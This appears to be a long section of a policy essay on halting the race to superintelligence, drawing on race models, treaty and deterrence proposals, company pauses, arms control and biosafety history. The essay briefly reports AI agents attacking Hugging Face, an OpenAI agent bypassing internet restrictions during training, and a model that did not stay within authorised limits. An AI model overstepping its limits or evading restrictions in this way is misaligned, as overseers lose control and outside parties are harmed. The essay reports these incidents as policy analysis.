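*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up to build AI first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

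Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. With n teams, it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

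The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1, so abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safer with fewer teams and less hostility between them. It is more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut its precautions. This complicates the case for inspections that would reveal what each side has built.

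The teams in this model cannot respond to one another once the race is under way, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the leading company gets further ahead of it. The paper mainly studies outcomes in which each company responds to the current position. Of these, only racing is stable if the danger is low, and only pacing is stable if it is high. In between, either can happen. Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company that hides its latest system can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

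The models give different results because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can use information only to judge how much risk to take, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to reward restraint. An agreement with inspections looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, as long as its members can respond quickly to what the inspectors find.

### States that refuse to join

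A treaty between only the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped. They expect most other states to join, partly in return for security and access to AI hardware, and propose putting increasing pressure on the rest.

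*Article I* of the draft treaty published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would use export controls to let only members own chips, or chip factories, that could lead to superintelligence. This would badly hurt a non-member that imports its chips, but would do less harm to one that already had a stockpile or its own factories.

Sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes penalise those who refuse to comply, but they work slowly, and a government that expects to finish building general AI within a year may decide to endure them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement recognises a right, as a last resort, to carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence.

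Article XII of the draft treaty authorises action where there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is building superintelligence or is about to. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which on the draft's reading may require striking first. No member would have to take part in an attack, however. Article I requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop development in states outside the treaty, so a small member could comply by not interfering.

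The legal argument for bombing data centres is weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments also deny that a state may strike before an attack is imminent. A country that never signed the treaty would reasonably object that others had no right to bomb its data centres for breaking rules it had not accepted. MIRI answers that a superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, so a ban that exempted countries that refused to sign would protect nobody. That follows if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but a state that refuses to sign probably doesn't believe it is.

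The threat of force is also much less credible against states with nuclear weapons. Members might strike a small country's only large data centre, but before striking a nuclear-armed state they would have to weigh the risk from its AI against the risk of starting a nuclear war.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers restrain one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals disable the project, starting with covert sabotage and escalating to cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, eventually, wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on chip supply chains and suggests that such a regime may arise by default. The threat alone might lead states to avoid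 provocative projects.

Under the MIRI draft, member states would use force to defend a rule they had agreed on and published. MAIM needs no such agreement, so it could work between governments that would never sign one. Each government would decide for itself when to act against a rival. MAIM's trigger also comes later, since Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AIs are doing fully automated AI research, and the MIRI draft prohibits large training runs well before that point.

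MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that if states wait to attack a rival's AI project until it has fully automated AI research, they will have too little time to act. Automation also increases gradually, so a state could keep taking small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. If the trigger were a capability that comes before full automation, rivals would have to judge from outside what even the developers cannot predict. Inspections would help, and under MAIM the threat of attack is meant to persuade states to accept them. But MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

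MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay may not deter a government that believes it is competing for permanent dominance, so its rivals would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make the risk of war much greater.

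AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how governments could misjudge a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that relied heavily on better algorithms. A government could miss a similar advance, or mistake a rival's new cloud-computing service for an attempt to build superintelligence.

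Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of being close to superintelligence in any given year. Spies notice 90% of the time when it is, and wrongly raise the alarm in 5% of the years when it isn't. In 1,000 years there would be 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three in four would be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to the "credible evidence" in the MIRI draft treaty, although its inspectors could check on members before anyone attacked.

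Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by restating the premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. If states will threaten sabotage anyway, clear rules may make the threats less dangerous. MIRI largely accepts the premise but would set the trigger earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which states can observe.

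Another approach is to make losing the race less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the belief that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and propose greater resilience as part of the answer. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In the example with a 20% risk of catastrophe, if resilience reduced the loss from coming second from 10 to 2, a government would need to be only 32% sure of its rival's restraint, down from 44%. Resilience would do little to change the choice of a government that thinks the risk is 5%, since it would still gain by crossing the line.

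### What companies stand to lose

The heads of two leading AI companies have described their position as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer it, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

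In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops cannot restart, and it may fear that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both companies race until disaster strikes. With more trust, they might stop at once or keep racing. Detecting a rival's stop faster can even make things worse for a while, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

Profit alone may not give companies enough reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a disaster costs a company only its future profits. Suppose that racing together would increase each company's profits by 10% a year, and that safety research moves half as fast as the companies can. Slowing to the pace of safety research would give up about 5% growth a year. If racing carried a constant annual risk of disaster, the companies would prefer to slow down only if that risk exceeded about 5%. A government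 that also counted everyone else's lives would want them to slow down at a far lower risk.

Investors add to the pressure, since they have paid for growth that has not happened yet. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* gave the company's target valuation as $1.4 trillion in September 2026. A company valued that highly before it makes a profit can't easily tell its shareholders that it has stopped developing its main product while competitors continue.

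Competition law makes it harder for companies to stop together. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output, whatever their motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. A court might treat an agreement to delay dangerous research more leniently, but a company's lawyers could not guarantee it.

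Companies may still lobby jointly for a law, and each may slow down by itself in the hope that others will follow. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing works in the second way. It requires no agreement, but each company must know how far the other has got, and exchanging that information privately is risky under antitrust law. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. Antitrust law is meant to prevent that, so an exemption would need a regulator to decide what the companies may coordinate.

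### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The old promise worked like a hard line for one company because it applied regardless of rivals' progress. The new condition fails in a close race, when restraint is most needed. If two level companies both adopted it, neither would have to pause because neither would have a significant lead.

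Companies stopped some work later that year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

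In September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

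These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI gave up a product launch and evidently still hoped to raise money, since the report of its trillion-dollar fundraising plans appeared a day after the news of the shelved model. But each pause followed a failure that the company had to fix anyway, and none required it to renounce a class of AI, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would hold back a model that worked well and seemed safe.

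Also in September, Amodei called for the whole industry to pace itself, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). These evaluators could reduce the secrecy that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if companies let them publish more than Anthropic let METR publish in October.

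OpenAI said it would resume the paused training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It gave no one outside the company the power to decide when training would resume.

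## What arms control shows

Governments have drawn hard lines before, against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and against at least one weapon that no army had yet used widely. Each time, they had to define what they were banning, decide who would check for violations, and choose how to respond to them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons for the time being. They promised not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they kept the right to nuclear energy and were promised help with it.

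The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members from having nuclear weapons, but inspectors mostly look for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits the uranium and plutonium that these members declare. It measures them in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. If the material could go into a weapon without much processing, inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month.

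Even a limit on a physical quantity can only be checked to within a margin of error. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg could go missing without a clear discrepancy in the accounts. That is ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and checks during the year.

A state can also come very close to a bomb without crossing the line, because the NPT sets no limit on enrichment. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade. Similarly, a company with a legal general model could need only a short program to turn it into a forbidden agent.

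Several states have broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or stayed outside it. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the IAEA learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. States then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, but each country decides whether to accept it. North Korea joined the treaty, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. It has kept its weapons despite heavy sanctions. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

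States have also used force. NTI's *Three Strikes* describes American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and Iran's failure to comply with its inspection obligations, as part of the background to the treaty's 2026 review. These strikes are the closest precedent for an attack on a data centre, and they made verification harder. After the first round, in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where its enriched uranium was.

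The NPT has still done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. This is due partly to the treaty and partly to American security guarantees, which gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Negotiators had already removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a call for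 the United States and Russia to replace New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that members could not agree even on this weaker text.

*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames Iran for the deadlock. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious talks about disarmament. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* quotes the conference's president as calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty remains in force, and inspections do not depend on a final document. The treaty has 191 member states and will next be reviewed in 2031, according to Việt Nam News' *11th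 NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026).

The complaint about disarmament matters for AI because a treaty could divide its members in a similar way. If the United States and China kept nearly all the world's large data centres, other members would want something in return, and they would remember how little disarmament they got under the NPT.

### The test bans

The line on nuclear testing moved as checking improved. In the early 1960s, scientists could detect explosions in the air from far away but could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other with its own instruments.

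After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the nuclear powers that had signed it moved their tests underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop weapons development, and the nuclear powers carried out more tests after it than before. France and China never signed it and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. A ban on large AI training runs could likewise fail to stop AI development if developers switched to methods that need less computation.

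In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each then had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, using a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock. If an analyst's value is too low by 0.35, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 440. In the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. Many seismologists replied that the American estimates were too high, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for measuring yields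 on site.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its monitoring network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. States accepted a limit of zero partly because detection had improved, but also because the Cold War had ended and computer simulations had reduced the need for tests. The treaty has never come into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet from 1999 to 2025, only North Korea announced a nuclear test. Even with a limit of zero, states can still dispute compliance, because distant sensors can miss an experiment with a tiny yield, and the United States has accused Russia of carrying out such experiments.

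### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. It forbids members to develop or hold biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same anthrax culture can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

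The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. It set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes. Together with military laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little inside evidence until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, but no international body punished Russia for it.

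The case also suggests that whistleblowers may be less useful than a simple calculation would indicate. If only 1,000 staff had known the programme's purpose, and each had an independent 1% chance of exposing it each year, someone would almost certainly have exposed it in the first year. But no senior insider reached the West for about 15 years. Soviet scientists faced severe punishment and could not easily travel, and many knew only their own part of the work. An AI company in a democracy would find it much harder to keep its staff silent, but a secret state project might not.

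In 1995 states began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the main counterexample. It also defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals and limits on quantities. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the most dangerous list, for uses such as testing gas masks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared stocks and ordinary chemical plants. By 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

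Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though the host may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop an inspection, whereas a single objection is enough under the MIRI draft on superintelligence. Yet no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 28 years, partly because a fruitless search would embarrass the member that asked for it.

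Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later blamed its air force for further chemical attacks. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival.

In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals did not include Novichoks, but its general ban on chemical weapons already covered them. Members added them to the lists the following year. An AI law could copy this structure, with a list of capabilities that inspectors can test for and a general clause that still applies when the list is out of date.

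Inspections worked for chemical weapons partly because armies and chemical companies had little to lose by them. Armies had masks and protective suits, which made gas less useful against them, and chemical companies made their money from fertiliser and plastics. Inspections for biological weapons were less promising, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from a tiny sample and destroy the evidence quickly.

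### A weapon forbidden early

In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty for weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It defines permanent blindness as vision below 20/200 in both eyes with no prospect of recovery, a threshold taken from eye medicine.

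Before the protocol banned blinding laser weapons, the United States had prototypes and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The protocol has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have adopted such weapons widely since. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the ban, because blinding soldiers offered no great military advantage. Armies also kept the lasers they most wanted, for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Aguirre's argument for tool AI similarly depends on customers accepting tools instead of general AI, but they would have to be nearly as content with tools as armies were with range-finders.

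### Autonomous weapons

The same convention is now the forum for discussing lethal autonomous weapons, the closest current case in AI. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a person activates such a weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. A line against these weapons has little to do with general intelligence, since a drone with a simple image classifier could cross it and an AI that ran a company would not.

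Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva for more than a decade. By December 2025 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS had provisionally agreed a description. Its *Rolling text* (2025) refers to a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The definition was therefore not the main obstacle when the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened on 16 November.

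Campaigners wanted the conference to order one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening talks. The conference did not agree. On 21 November it gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In 2028 the experts are to recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding.

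*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

Løvold belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his headline blames both Russia and the United States. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, diplomats said Russia obstructed deliberately, while the American delegates looked for a compromise but were reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The same article counts China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

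The previous review conference, in 2021, had already given the experts a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which GGE on LAWS (2022) reproduces. Five years later, "an instrument" had replaced "possible measures" as the object of "elaborate". The UN's disarmament chief nevertheless called this a "significant achievement", and a binding protocol remains possible.

In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations, Anews reports. But the convention requires consensus among its 128 parties, so a single state can block a decision.

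Supporters of a ban could negotiate it in a separate forum, as states did for the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Even without the great powers, the landmine treaty led its members to clear minefields and destroy stocks. But a ban on general AI that the United States and China did not join would not cover most of the companies able to build such systems.

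### Why inspections are hard to accept

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that agreements are rare because the information needed to verify them can also help an attacker. Rivals could save money by agreeing not to arm, but each needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that the other is complying. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, no agreement works, even when both would prefer one.

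If a country hides 10 missiles among 100 shelters, an enemy that wants to destroy them all has to hit every shelter. If inspectors open all the shelters to confirm that there are only 10 missiles, they also learn where the missiles are, and the enemy then needs to hit only 10 shelters. The country could move the missiles after the inspection, but it would have to finish moving them before an attack could arrive.

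Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons but obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Iraq had some reason to fear the inspectors. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security forces. The United States had bombed some of those forces the month before the reports.

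The theory helps explain why the 1963 test ban succeeded where talks on a wider ban had failed, since neither side had to let inspectors into its territory. For AI, it favours rules that inspectors can check with simple external measurements, such as counting chips. A rule based on what a system can do may describe the danger better than a compute cap but be harder for rivals to accept, because inspectors would need access to the model itself.

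### How far the comparison fits AI

The table compares the forbidden weapons with general AI on four points that affected how easily states could ban them.

| Forbidden technology | Commercial value | Main developers | What a copy requires | Evidence of harm before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None, though reactors are valuable | Governments | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
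| Biological weapons | None, though medical research is valuable | Governments | A living sample and the skill to grow it | Japanese attacks in China in the Second World War |
| Chemical weapons | Almost none, though many ingredients are valuable | Governments, with chemical companies | Ingredients and a plant | The First World War and later attacks |
| Blinding lasers | None | Governments and arms companies | A specialised factory | Known effects of lasers on the eye |
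| General AI | Potentially enormous | Private companies | A copy of a file, plus chips to run it | No demonstration that experts agree on |

General AI differs from the weapons covered by these treaties most in its commercial value. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a large private industry can operate under inspection, but no chemical company depended on selling nerve gas. The leading AI companies are trying to build something close to the system that Aguirre would forbid. A ban would need to offer them and their governments something valuable instead, as the NPT offered civilian nuclear energy.

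Private development of AI may be less of an obstacle to a treaty than it seems. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make the forbidden activities a crime at home, and a government can fine a company or close its data centre far more easily than it can discipline another government. Companies cause more difficulty while a treaty is being negotiated, because they can lobby against it and usually know more about their systems than the officials negotiating it.

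Because models can be copied, AI resembles biology more than nuclear physics. Inspectors could watch members of the Chemical Weapons Convention burn nerve agent, but nobody can prove that a laboratory has deleted its last copy of a model. The nuclear comparison still partly holds, because a copied model is of little use on a large scale without chips. But the "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, has stayed at 8 kg for decades, while the computation needed for a given AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If the significant quantity shrank that fast, it would drop to about 300 grams in three years, and inspectors would have to search for much smaller thefts.

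The lack of an agreed demonstration of the danger may be the hardest difference to overcome. Despite their other disagreements, Americans and Soviets agreed in 1963 about what a hydrogen bomb does to a city. There is no such agreement about whether a more capable AI would escape control altogether, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not settle the question. States did ban blinding lasers because of a predicted danger, but they gave up very little by doing so.

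Even after Hiroshima demonstrated what nuclear weapons could do, states took 23 years to open the NPT for signature, and by then five of them had the bomb. They could wait that long because nuclear weapons cannot design more advanced ones. If Aguirre is right that progress would run away once AI matches human AI researchers, governments that wait until AI at that level has been demonstrated may have much less time to negotiate.

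## What biosafety shows

Several times since 1974, biologists have halted or restricted research in their own field, with no inspectors and no power to punish anyone. They have sometimes done this much faster than states negotiate treaties. Governments later turned some of these restrictions into rules.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a simple way to make bacteria copy foreign DNA, so many more laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments.

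In a July 1974 letter in Science, Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until researchers had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria could copy. Nobody is known to have broken the halt.

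The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended in February 1975 with a meeting at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 140 people, mostly biologists, agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead with precautions that matched its risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their conclusions into guidelines in June 1976.

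The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria. Under one of the stricter standards, no more than one in 100 million of these could survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so 10,000 might still survive a spill, which is why the guidelines required physical containment as well. A few experiments, such as copying the genes for very potent toxins, stayed forbidden.

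NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. In 1979, for example, a team at NIH reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most experiments and replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case review. From 1982, diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

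A revised version of the guidelines is still in force. NIH (2026) describes them as a condition of its funding, so they do not bind a company that takes no NIH money. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards, including unmodified germs.

Scientists had little to lose by complying in 1974. Few laboratories had the skills for the work, and most depended on public grants that a funder could withdraw. The halt lasted seven months and left them plenty of other experiments to do. Those who called for it were also giving up their own work. The rules that followed came under more strain from competition. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

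Critics describe Asilomar as a pause that scientists arranged on their own terms. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, and most participants wanted to get back to work. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists who had set up their own fire brigade. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it because he thought the danger had been imaginary. Relaxing the rules was reasonable if the evidence had changed, but the episode is weak evidence of whether scientists would obey an indefinite ban.

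### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. It became feasible after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap and fairly simple tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that using edited embryos to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it, but they did not rule it out permanently.

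In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had warned about them publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because China had regulations against implanting edited embryos but no criminal offence that directly covered it until 2021.

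No other scientist is known to have produced a gene-edited baby. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that scientific consensus and the law in 70 countries still treat the practice as too dangerous.

But He has not been entirely shut out of science. In an interview with The New York Times, relayed in January 2026 by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, he said he was editing genes again in a Beijing laboratory, though only in mice. He has lost his passport, but he lives in a government-backed research centre and says a state-funded medical academy has offered him a post. Benjamin Hurlbut, an American academic who has known him for years, believes China now regards him as a potential asset. If so, competition between states has already weakened the penalty for crossing this line.

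The technical case against germline editing is weakening too. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of whole chromosomes. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In 2026 two teams used it to edit early human embryos much more precisely than CRISPR-Cas9 had allowed. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the work, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing "a non-starter". She now thinks it could become possible for treating disease. Scientists still see serious obstacles to doing it safely.

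The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) notes that the prospect of engineered embryos has long alarmed bioethicists. Many of their objections, such as the fear that parents will select children for desirable traits, do not depend on how often editing causes errors. A norm that rests mainly on safety will lose support as the method improves, so bioethicists will need to defend it on other grounds. Commercial interest is also growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. That same year, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

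### Making pathogens more dangerous

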